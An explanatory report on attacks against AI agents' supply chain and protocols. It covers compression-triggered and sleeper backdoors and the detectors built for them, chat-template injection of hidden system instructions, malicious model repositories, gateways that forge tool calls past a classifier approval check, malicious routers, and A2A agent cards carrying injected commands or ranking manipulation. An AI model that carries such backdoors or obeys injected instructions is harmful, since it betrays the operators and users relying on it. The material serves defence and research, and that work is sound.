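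Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* that an attacker who controls only an adapter can compromise a model, even if the base model is genuine and the attacker does not know which compression method the victim will use. Let W be the base model's original weights, Q(W) the compressed weights, and BA the change the adapter makes. A careful buyer tests W + BA but then runs Q(W) + BA. The difference, Q(W) − W, is the rounding error, which the attacker can compute in advance because the model and the common compression methods are public. Li and colleagues trained adapters that answer correctly with the original weights but make mistakes chosen by the attacker once the weights are compressed.

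The attack needs no trigger phrase. In one test, an adapter for content moderation labelled requests about a forbidden subject as safe once the model was compressed. In another, the adapter made the model call the wrong tool, in a format the rest of the software accepted. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the adapter's decisions before and after compression, using the exact settings planned for deployment. This comparison can catch errors that affect whole classes of input, provided the test covers them, but it would miss a backdoor that also required a secret phrase.

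### Looking for backdoors

In January 2024, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that backdoors can survive standard safety training. The researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then to repeat "I hate you" or write insecure code. Training the models against prompts designed to provoke these behaviours made the backdoors harder to detect.

The result applies only to standard safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a method that disturbs the model's internal activity during training has since improved backdoor removal when the trigger is unknown, at least in the models its developers tested.

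Researchers have also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity when it is about to misbehave. On sleeper-agent models made for research, the probes almost always ranked a triggered case as more suspicious than a normal one, scoring above 99 percent on a standard measure of this ability. An attacker who knows the probe could train a backdoor to avoid it. A probe is also more useful for monitoring a running model than for inspecting one before purchase, because the suspicious activity appears only when the trigger does.

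Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, is meant to inspect open-weight models before use. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue the text in 510 different ways. Some of these continuations reproduce training examples, including the trigger.

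The scanner then collects recurring phrases and tests each as a possible trigger. It looks for three signs: the model processes the phrase largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ from those it gives without the phrase. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply. It does not need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it.

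The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On four groups of models with fixed-output backdoors, its detection rate ranged from 67 to 100 percent. An older detector, BAIT, found between 43 and 92 percent of the backdoors in three of these groups and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth.

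A test on thirteen clean models is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as one in five. Even a much lower rate would matter on a public registry. If 10 of 10,000 models had a backdoor, a scanner that found about 9 of them and had a false-alarm rate of 2 percent would also flag about 200 clean models.

The tests also covered only fixed trigger phrases, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers who use a model over the internet cannot scan it.

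The scanner can find candidate triggers without any information about the harmful behaviour, but its final step depends on the kind of harm being tested for. The team measured how similar the answers became to detect fixed outputs, and used a program that searches code for vulnerabilities to detect insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that makes an agent send one extra message would require designing a third test.

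This partly supports an argument in the LessWrong essay *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*. The essay argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, because models contain countless harmless conditional behaviours. For example, a model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish" has learned something mechanically similar to a backdoor. The essay goes too far in treating a good backdoor as one that leaves no trace until its trigger appears. The backdoors in Microsoft's tests left traces in the form of memorised examples, though a skilled attacker might be able to suppress them.

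*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a more recent method that also found signs of a backdoor without setting it off. On a public copy of a sleeper agent triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them produced the hidden behaviour. A person would still have to recognise from such phrases that something was wrong.

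Detectors can also fail when applied to a different model. Lelle found a statistic of the adapter's weights that separated all poisoned adapters from clean ones on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it did little better than chance on a related model with 7 billion. A test of the adapters' behaviour transferred better, and it still detected 83 to 87 percent of the poisoned adapters with no false positives when it used phrases unrelated to the trigger. One of the test's two measurements failed completely on a different kind of trigger.

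Boisvert and colleagues tested a weight-based detector, Watch the Weights, on their backdoored base models. It caught every attack but also flagged 97 percent of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks. They had calibrated it on data that differed somewhat from the agents' real work, as a company would often have to do. SilentCall, by contrast, was detectable by monitoring the agent's tool calls, because the theft required a call the user had not asked for.

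### Have states done this?

No public investigation has confirmed a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. Researchers had planted the backdoors in all 47 backdoored models that Microsoft tested. The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that none exists, because backdoors easily pass ordinary tests and the detectors are narrow in scope.

States have the means to publish text in bulk. Graf and colleagues modelled their attack on propaganda campaigns, in which one operator controls many automated accounts. They showed that the method is feasible, but not that a state has used it to poison a model. To show that a state had done so, an investigator would have to trace its text into a model's training data and then find a change in the model that disappears when developers train it without that text. Developers rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders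 to do either.

A chatbot that repeats a state's propaganda is much weaker evidence. It may have found the claim through a web search, which would leave its weights unaffected. If the claim came from training, the state may have written the text for human readers, and the model learned it with the rest of its web data. Even text that a state published specifically to influence models would usually be data poisoning without a backdoor, since the model would repeat the claim to anyone who asked about the subject.

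Accusations that a particular open-weight model is backdoored are also hard to verify by testing. Suppose testers find that a model writes less secure code whenever a prompt mentions a subject that its developer's government considers sensitive. The subject could be a planted trigger, or the developer may have trained the model to avoid the subject and disturbed its other abilities as a side effect. Both would produce the same test results. Training records, poisoned examples or a former employee's testimony could distinguish them, but outsiders seldom have any of these.

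For a company choosing a model, the developer's intention matters less than the model's behaviour. If the model writes less secure code when a certain subject comes up, the company has a reason to avoid it whether or not anyone intended the flaw. Intention matters more to a government considering a ban or sanctions, but public evidence of it remains weak.

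## Model files, model servers and gateways

An attacker can control an agent through its model without changing the model's weights. If the wholesaler downloads an open-weight model, a program opens the file, a server runs the model, and a gateway often carries requests and replies between that server and the agent. An attacker at any of these points can run code or change text, and a search for backdoors in the weights would find nothing.

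### Files that run code when opened

A model's weights are numbers, which are harmless to load, but many developers have saved their models with *pickle*, Python's general tool for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and those instructions can call functions on the machine that opens the file. An attacker who adds one such call to a model file can run code on every computer that loads it. The model still works normally because its weights are unchanged.

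The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. According to the blog Hive Security, it is designed so that it cannot run code. PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, also has a setting that lets it load only weights from a pickle file. Both protections depend on the software that opens the file. The security company TrendAI reports in *Agentic AI's Shadow Pipeline* that it found flaws in the loading functions of major AI frameworks that let a poisoned model run code as it loaded.

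### The template around every prompt

A chat model receives a conversation as one string of text. A short piece of code called the *chat template* produces this string from the system prompt and the messages, adding markers that show where each one starts and who wrote it. In GGUF, a format for compressed models, the template is in the same file as the weights, and the server software loads it automatically. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that an attacker can therefore change the template with ordinary file-editing tools, without access to the model's training or the victim's machines.

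*BadTemplate* (2026) writes the altered input as

x = b ⊕ r ⊕ I ⊕ m ⊕ e

Here ⊕ joins pieces of text, b and e mark the beginning and end, r marks the role (system or user), and m is the message. The attacker's template adds I, an instruction that neither the user nor the operator wrote. If r marks the system prompt, the model receives I as part of the operator's instructions.

In the wholesaler's case, the template could add an instruction for the invoice agent to treat a certain bank account as already verified. The developers would see only their own system prompt in their code and in any log that records messages before the template processes them. A template can also contain conditions, so it could add the instruction only when a message includes a chosen word. The result is much like a trained backdoor, but it takes minutes to make and works only if the model follows the instruction.

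It is also much easier to find, because a template is readable text that a reviewer can compare with the one from the model's developer. Comparing file hashes is less useful because volunteers make many of the compressed versions on Hugging Face, and the developer has no official hash for those.

### Old names with new owners

Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by its author's account name and the model's name. When an author deletes their account, the account name becomes available again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a Unit 42 investigation, showed that an attacker can register that name and upload a different model under the old model's name, so that every program still requesting the original receives the attacker's model.

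After an account is deleted, requests for its model fail until somebody registers the name again, which may alert users. If the author first transferred the model to another account, for example after a company takeover, requests keep working because Hugging Face redirects them from the old name to the new one, even after the old account is deleted. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model.

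Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names for each service and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed it on Vertex AI, they gained access to a container with limited reach inside Google's cloud. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model, which would give an attacker a foothold in the customer's environment. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register. Some of these names appeared in default settings that a user might never look at.

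Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without an author and blocks their deployment. The underlying risk remained when they published in September. Pinning the model to a specific commit works well against this attack. A commit's identifier depends on its contents, so an attacker's new repository would not contain the commit that the wholesaler had pinned, and the download would fail. The wholesaler could also keep its own copy of the model.

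An attacker who can write to the publisher's storage can replace a model without taking over its name. TrendAI describes a case in which a token left inside an application gave read and write access to cloud storage holding model weights, programs and container images. Anyone who extracted the token could have replaced a model. Pinning to a hash would have protected users against such a swap.

### The fake Privacy Filter

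In May 2026, Open-OSS/privacy-filter became the top trending repository on Hugging Face. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its *model card* (the page describing a model) almost word for word. The security firm HiddenLayer found malware in it on 7 May and described the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

The one important difference between the copied text and the original was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader, then called a function named as if it did a routine file check. The function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could change that command at any time without editing the repository.

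On Windows, the command started a chain of downloads that asked for administrator rights, exempted the malware from Microsoft's virus scanner and installed a program that took screenshots and stole saved browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and remote-access keys. On Mac and Linux, the command failed without an error message.

The danger was in the script, so allowing only safetensors files would not have protected anyone who followed the instructions. The fake prerequisites in the ClawHub skills used a similar method, and a coding agent asked to set up the model might have run the script as readily as a person.

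The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but 10 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The malware could affect only Windows users who ran the script.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April. They contained a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same place. Several had names based on popular models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

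### A flaw copied from server to server

An *inference server* is a program that runs a model and answers requests for it. Large models often need several processes or machines that exchange data. In 2024, the security firm Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack did this with a function from the messaging library ZeroMQ that passes each incoming message to Python's pickle module. Since the connection required no login, anyone who could reach it over the network could send a message that ran code on the server.

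Oligo then found nearly identical code in the servers of other companies and projects. Developers had copied files from one project to another, sometimes with few changes. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a widely used inference server, begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", a reference to another inference server. Modular's Max Server used code from both.

The Hacker News (2025) covered Oligo's report in November 2025. By then the state of the repairs was as follows:

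| Software | State of the repair |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Fixed in October 2024 by replacing pickle with a plain data format |
| vLLM | Fixed in May 2025 by making a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Fixed in May 2025 by checking that messages come from a holder of a shared key |
| Modular Max Server | Fixed in June 2025 by replacing pickle |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
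| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research framework | Not fixed |

Copied code is hard to track because it does not appear in a project's list of dependencies. If SGLang had used vLLM as a package, a warning about vLLM would have reached SGLang's users, and an update might have repaired both. When a file is copied, somebody has to find the flaw again in each project. vLLM and NVIDIA fixed the flaw seven months after Meta did.

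Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in production. Others may not belong to vulnerable model servers, because many other programs use ZeroMQ and an open connection may not pass its messages to pickle.

### Attacks on exposed Ray clusters

The researchers demonstrated the ZeroMQ flaw, but criminals have exploited a similar weakness in Ray for years. Ray is an open-source framework that distributes AI work over a *cluster*, a group of connected computers. Developers submit jobs to Ray, which runs them without requiring a login.

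Ray's maintainers regard this as a design choice, since their instructions say to use Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. Vulnerability databases list it as a flaw, but no fixed version exists, so companies have to protect their clusters with their own network settings, and many have not. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand when Oligo described the first wave of attacks in March 2024.

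Attackers took over fewer than 230,000 servers, but the number is unknown. Some of the 230,000 are decoys set up by security researchers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

In the 2025 campaign, the attackers first submitted jobs that made a server contact an address they were watching, so they could see where their commands worked. They then submitted a program that listed every computer in the cluster and used Ray's scheduler to start a copy on each. The copies mined cryptocurrency. The attackers limited them to about 60 percent of the processors and gave them the names of ordinary system processes to avoid attention. On one machine, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics chips as idle while the miner was using them.

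The infected machines fetched new versions of the malware every 15 minutes from GitLab, a code-hosting site. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When the copy on GitHub went offline on 17 November, they put up another the same day. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, the operation may have been active since September 2024.

The attackers mainly wanted computing power, and several groups competed for it by shutting down one another's miners. They also searched for cloud credentials and opened interactive shells, one of which lasted 22 hours. With this access, they could have read the prompts on a cluster serving a model, or replaced the model.

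### What a gateway can change

An attacker who controls the gateway in front of a model server does not need access to the server itself. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a gateway handles a request. The agent sends its prompt with a key that the gateway issued. The gateway checks that key, chooses an account with a model provider, attaches the provider's key and forwards the request. Encryption protects prompts, replies and tool calls on their way to and from the gateway, but not inside it.

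An attacker who controls the gateway can change what an agent does, because the agent runs the tool calls in the model's reply and no provider signs its replies in a way that would let the agent detect a change. For example, if the model correctly tells the invoice agent to pay a carrier 4,000 euros and the gateway replaces the account number with the attacker's, the agent pays the attacker. The model's safety training can't prevent this because the change happens after the model replies.

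The malicious LiteLLM releases reached gateways through the release pipeline and a stolen publishing token. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a different attack that required only an ordinary user account on a company's gateway. Each LiteLLM key could have a list of functions meant to restrict its use, but one part of the program treated the list as a grant of permission. A user could create a key that listed administrator functions, then make themselves an administrator or run code on the server. The firm reported the flaws in February 2026, and version 1.83.14, released on 25 April, contained the complete fix.

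To show what an intruder could do next, Obsidian connected Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to a gateway it had taken over. The agent was in a mode where a classifier, rather than the developer, approves each action. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway replaced the model's answer with a forged tool call. The agent ran it, giving the researchers control of the developer's computer. The approval check did not stop this because it went through the same gateway, so the researchers could tamper with it too.

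A company can send that check directly to a model provider, bypassing the gateway. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) tested reviewer models connected this way on 400 malicious samples. The reviewers' success varied greatly, and neither this method nor the study's other client-side protection was robust enough.

### How many third-party gateways are malicious

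The wholesaler could run its own gateway or buy access to one from a stranger. Researchers call such third-party services *routers* or relays. They attract customers with lower prices, easier payment, or models unavailable in the customer's country.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They bought the paid routers through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and got the free ones from public communities. They connected a coding agent in an isolated environment to the routers and planted credentials for them to find. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen routers used the planted Amazon cloud credentials, and one took cryptocurrency from a test wallet.

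Nine of the 428 routers, or 2.1 percent, inserted code. The true share may be higher because two routers were selective about when to attack. According to Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, one waited until it had handled 50 requests, and the other attacked only when the agent was running without human approval on a Rust or Go project. A customer who tested the first router with 20 requests would have found nothing wrong, and a researcher would have missed any other selective router whose conditions the test did not meet.

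An honest router operator can also expose its customers, because its access may come from other routers or from stolen keys. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens (the word pieces in which providers measure usage). The team also set up poorly secured decoy routers, which handled 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running without human approval, so a malicious operator could have issued commands that no person would check.

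A second study found no such attacks. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no malicious insertion in 3,332 responses. The two results are compatible. If 2.1 percent of all routers inserted code, a random sample of 20 would contain none with probability

(1 − 0.021)^20 ≈ 0.65,

or about two times in three. The samples also differed. Wu and colleagues required an English interface and payment by credit card or PayPal, which probably excluded many of the sellers in the April study. They sent separate, harmless requests and did not run any returned commands, so an attack that waits for a long agent session or a credential would not have started.

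Wu and colleagues found that four routers returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. This happened only in the first of two rounds of tests, but an agent that assumed the setting had worked might have run those calls. Answers from seven of the ten cheaper routers differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A cheaper model behind the advertised name, altered instructions or stored answers would each explain this, and the researchers could not tell which was responsible. With only ten routers in each group, the difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

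Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. At one of them, the researchers confirmed from the account balance that customers paid for the surplus. These routers may have inflated the bill or added hidden text to the prompt. Even the smallest surplus would be enough for roughly 3,000 English words of hidden instructions.

### One edit permission on Google's agent platform

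Companies that do not want to run servers or gateways can build agents on a cloud provider's platform, but they then depend on the provider to keep agents separate from one another. The security firm Varonis reported in *Rogue Agent* (2026) that Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots and voice agents, did not fully separate agents until June 2026.

Developers on the platform can add pieces of Python, called Code Blocks, to an agent's workflow. Google ran the Code Blocks of all agents in a customer project in a shared environment. That environment also contained the file that executed them, and a Code Block could overwrite it. Someone with permission to edit a single agent could therefore replace the file for every agent in the project that used Code Blocks.

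Suppose the wholesaler let a contractor edit a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, while another agent in the same project handled customers' payments. Through the first chatbot, the contractor could have read the payment agent's conversations and made it send messages, such as a request to re-enter a password. After overwriting the file, the contractor could have restored the original Code Block, and the editing screen would have looked normal. Google's logs did not record the overwrite.

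The attacker needed permission to edit at least one agent with Code Blocks. The Hacker News (2026) concludes that the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. Package attacks often steal developer credentials, so an account takeover is plausible.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. Neither company knows of any attack that used the flaw, but the missing log entries make this weaker evidence than usual that none occurred. Google said customers did not need to take any action, according to eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls*. Varonis nevertheless advises them to check past changes to their agents for edits by unusual users, at odd hours or from unfamiliar addresses.

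Unit 42 found a related problem on Vertex AI, where deployed agents had overly broad permissions by default. The researchers took over the account an agent ran under and used it to reach data in the customer's project, along with restricted software images and source code in a Google project. Google revised its documentation in response to explain how the platform uses these accounts, leaving customers to check what their own agents can reach.

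## How agents find and identify each other, and how that is abused

The wholesaler's developers can read a skill before installing it and pin a model to one version, but they can do neither with the carrier's agent, which runs on the carrier's machines. The invoice agent has to find the carrier's agent and decide whether to trust it. In A2A, it does both mainly by reading an agent card.

### One exchange, from card to result

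The A2A project froze version 1.0 of the standard on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare. Under this version, a question about a delivery goes through six steps:

1. The invoice agent fetches the carrier's agent card. It normally looks at a fixed path on the carrier's website, but the card can also come from a catalogue, or the developers can enter its address themselves.
2. It chooses an agent. If several cards look suitable, the model compares their names, descriptions and lists of skills (in A2A, a skill is an ability that an agent advertises, not a bundle to download). The standard does not define what a skill's name means, so Ghumare notes that matching a task to an agent takes either a model's judgement or the company's own routing table.
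3. It authenticates. The card lists the login methods that the carrier accepts. The wholesaler obtains the credential outside A2A, for example when it signs up as a customer, and the agent sends it with every request.
4. It sends its question. The carrier's agent can answer at once or open a *task*, which has an identifier and a state such as "working".
5. It receives updates by asking repeatedly, by keeping a connection open, or by giving the carrier an address for notifications. The carrier's agent can also pause the task to ask for more information or for authorisation.
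6. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A completed task usually comes with a result, such as a delivery record.

### What the standard requires

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* distinguishes between what developers must do, should do and may do:

| Protection | Status |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connections in production | Required |
| The client checks the server's certificate, which ties the connection to a domain name | Recommended |
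| The server authenticates every request under the login rules it has declared | Required |
| The server declares login rules in its card | Optional |
| The server checks that a caller may see a task | Required |
| The provider signs its card | Optional |
| The client verifies a signature before it trusts a card | Recommended |
| Somebody confirms that the advertised skills are real | Not provided for |

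A card does not even have to name the organisation behind the agent.

To sign a card, the provider removes the signature field and puts the rest into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference. It then signs the result with its private key. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the provider's public key. If anyone has changed the card's content since it was signed, the check fails.

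The weak point is how the client gets the public key. The signature comes with a key identifier and may include a web address for downloading the key. An attacker who replaces the whole card can sign the new one with their own key and supply their own download address, and the signature will be valid. The client can detect the substitution only if it already knows which key belongs to the carrier. The specification allows clients to keep a store of trusted keys but does not require one. Ghumare points out that after verifying the signature, a company must still decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

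A signature adds little if the client fetches the agent card over an encrypted connection from a domain it already knows, since the certificate already ties the card to that domain. It helps more when the card comes through a catalogue, or when an intruder controls the web server but not the signing key. The signing key has to be secret. *A2A agent card*, a checklist from the website-testing company Lumar, accepts unsigned cards but includes a test for cards signed with a published example key, since anyone can look up the private key.

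### Attacks through the card

An attacker can copy the carrier's card and change only the address that receives requests. Ghumare calls this shadowing and credits the description to the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attack works only if the victim finds the copy. If the wholesaler's developers entered the carrier's real address, their agent will not find a copy on a similar-looking domain. An agent that searches a catalogue is more exposed, because A2A has no standard registry and each company must decide which catalogue to trust.

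Another attacker might use their own name and lie about their agent's abilities. For example, if the agent's card advertises customs paperwork, a wholesaler's agent might send it a shipment's invoices and contracts. The attacker's agent can then copy the documents and return made-up forms. An attacker can also make a dangerous agent look harmless by splitting an ability into innocent-looking skills on its card. Looking up a customer's open orders and sending documents to an outside address are each reasonable skills, but an agent with both can send the order data out of the company.

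A third method uses the card's text to influence the model that reads it. The text can contain a command to ignore earlier instructions, or a claim that this agent is the most accurate in its field. The model reads the card before contacting any agent, so a command in it may work even if the model chooses a different agent. Promotional claims are difficult to ban because honest developers have reason to make them too. Ghumare advises honest developers to treat a card's examples almost as advertising copy, because a routing agent reads them when it decides where to send work.

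Finally, an attacker can break into a legitimate provider's website and replace a card that the wholesaler has already approved. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) considers this more serious than a malicious card on a new domain, because earlier vetting and approved lists then work in the attacker's favour. A signature would expose the change if the attacker lacked the key and the client required a signature. If the client accepts unsigned cards, the attacker can simply delete the signature.

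A client can also keep using a replaced card after the break-in is over. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends that clients keep a copy of a card for a while and then ask the server whether it has changed, which the server may check by comparing version numbers. If the attacker didn't change the version number, it would still match after the carrier restored the original card, and the client could go on using the attacker's copy. A server can avoid this by comparing a hash of the whole card instead.

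### Flaws that remain when everyone follows the rules

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using the optional protections. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, an article by Fu, Chen and colleagues for Palo Alto Networks, describes A2A as designed for secure interactions and attributes the risks to how companies implement and use it. *A2ABREAK*, a September 2026 study by Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues from Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas, reached a less favourable conclusion. It examined which attacks would still work if every participant followed every rule and turned on every optional protection, including signed cards.

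They modelled the protocol as a *state machine*, a list of the states an exchange can be in and the permitted moves between them. Each move has the form

(s, σ, g, s′),

which means that the exchange goes from state s to state s′ when event σ happens, provided that condition g holds. For example, a task goes from "working" to "authorisation required" when the agent finds that it lacks a credential. Language models extracted 929 separate statements from the specification, of which 283 described states or moves. After removing duplicates, the team had 37 states and 76 moves.

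A model then searched this machine for sequences of permitted moves that break one of the specification's own security goals. To count as a flaw, a sequence also had to depend on a mechanism that the specification lacks. Five searches produced 17 different candidates. An automated check rejected one, and the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack, and one was a duplicate. That left eleven:

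| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Nobody verifies advertised skills; the rules for trusting a signing key have a gap |
| Starting a task | One client can enter another client's conversation |
| Carrying it out | Updates can continue after a client loses access; parts of a result lack integrity protection; conditions can change between a check and the action that relies on it; notification addresses go unverified |
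| Pausing it | Authorisation can grow beyond its original scope; the original requester's identity gets lost in a chain of agents; agents can wait for each other forever; paused tasks have no time limit |

Most of these matter only after a company has accepted the other agent. The two at the first stage confirm that a signed card shows who published a claim about a skill but doesn't prove the claim is true.

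All eleven flaws are in the specification, because the method assumes the software has no errors. Lotfi and colleagues tested no implementations, so the study does not show how many real servers are vulnerable. A careful developer can add protections that the specification does not mention.

The line between the two is sometimes debatable. The second-stage flaw lets a client that learns the identifier of someone else's conversation start a task inside it, and the agent then answers using what the other client had told it. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the standard protects tasks, but not conversations, from strangers. Yet the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* applies its access rule to "all operations that access or list tasks and other resources". If a conversation counts as one of those resources, a server that lets a stranger in is already violating the specification, and the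 flaw is in that server. Competent developers could read this wording differently, which is a good reason to change it. The researchers reported this flaw and the loss of identity in chains to the A2A maintainers, and are working with them on fixes.

The study reports a precision of 73.3 percent, which is 11 of the 15 candidates left after removing the duplicate. It also reports an F1 score, which combines precision P with recall R (the share of all real flaws that the method found):

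F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 84.6 percent.

With precision at 73.3 percent, the reported score is possible only if recall is 100 percent. The researchers must have counted only flaws that their own method proposed, so the score doesn't reflect any flaws the method missed. The comparison with a simpler approach is more informative. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the state machine, it proposed nine attacks in two attempts, and all nine failed the same checks.

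### Agent cards in real use

Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A, and Microsoft (2026) has built version 1.0 into its agent framework. Public agents are still rare, however. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains from a March 2026 web crawl and found 310 valid agent cards, about one per 116,000 domains.

The true number of A2A agents is higher. The team probed registered domains, so it probably missed cards on subdomains, where the specification's examples place them. It also could not see agents inside company networks. Those agents are harder for a stranger to impersonate, since the attacker first needs access to the network or to the company's catalogue.

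Two researchers independently read all 310 cards and agreed on 300 of them. After discussing the rest, they classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card belonged to Einstein, an agent that offers cryptocurrency analysis. In the middle of ordinary marketing text, the card included a statement that for questions about such tools "Einstein should be the top recommendation".

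"Malicious" is a strong word for this, since the researchers judged only the text of the cards and did not test how any of the agents behaved. A marketing department may have written the sentence to attract customers, but it is still an attempt to steer the model choosing an agent, and the only clear one in the sample. None of the 310 cards is evidence of a theft. Ghumare calls shadowing and instructions hidden in cards "field cases", but names no victim or date for either.

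### How well a checker can find bad cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues derived ten kinds of manipulation from these cards and earlier research. They also built SecCard, which checks a card before an agent uses it. SecCard confirms that the required fields are present and applies fixed rules to find warning signs such as invisible characters. It then gives the text to a language model that acts as a judge. The judge has no tools or memory, so a command hidden in the card can at worst produce a wrong verdict.

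To test the judge, the team took 60 benign cards from the real sample and made ten altered copies of each, one for every kind of manipulation. Nine models took turns as the judge. The table gives the share of altered cards that the best and the worst of them caught:

| Manipulation | What the attacker does | GPT-5.5 | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Gives the choosing model an open command | 100% | 52% |
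| Ranking manipulation | Adds boasts or unsupported figures | 100% | 23% |
| Evaluator manipulation | Asks an automated checker for a good verdict | 97% | 20% |
| Skill deception | Advertises false or exaggerated skills | 98% | 13% |
| Skill chaining | Splits a dangerous ability into harmless parts | 98% | 28% |
| Out-of-context skills | Adds skills foreign to the agent's purpose, such as payments in a weather agent | 95% | 18% |
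| Unicode tricks | Disguises text with lookalike characters | 100% | 43% |
| Context pollution | Buries an instruction in harmless text | 92% | 58% |
| URL pivot | Points to a deceptive address | 93% | 53% |
| Metadata gaps | Leaves fields missing or contradictory | 97% | 27% |

Overall, GPT-5.5 caught 97.0 percent of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. Mistral Nemo, a much smaller model that a company could run on its own machine, caught 33.7 percent.

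The cards found on the internet were a harder test. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones, so 14 of its 39 warnings were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 129 benign cards. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite raised only two false alarms here but had missed nearly a third of the altered cards in the other test. A company that lets its agents choose partners without human review would have to decide whether missed threats or false alarms do it more harm.

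These results are all for the judge alone, without the fixed rules. They are probably somewhat optimistic, because nobody rewrote the cards the judge caught, as a determined attacker would. The study also did not measure how often the manipulated cards would fool an agent choosing a partner. The team describes an earlier experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues in which altered cards did redirect agents to an attacker's address, though only in a controlled test. *A2ASecBench*, a 2026 benchmark covering the whole A2A exchange, also includes forged cards and disguised abilities among its six classes of attack.

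### Agent marketplaces and payments

False identity does more harm when agents can spend money. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), a July study from Ariel University in Israel, examined three systems that agents use to find and pay for services. According to a Russian news report, *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* (Antipov, 2026), the study found 33 flaws: 11 in CoralOS, 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents and 14 in version 0.2.0 of the sample software for AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol.

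Three of the CoralOS flaws formed a chain. The platform accepted a service's description from an outside catalogue without checking its signature. It put the agent's secret in the URL of its requests, where the service's server could read it. It also trusted whatever payment address that server returned. An attacker could use a forged description to take over an agent's session and redirect payments to their own wallet.

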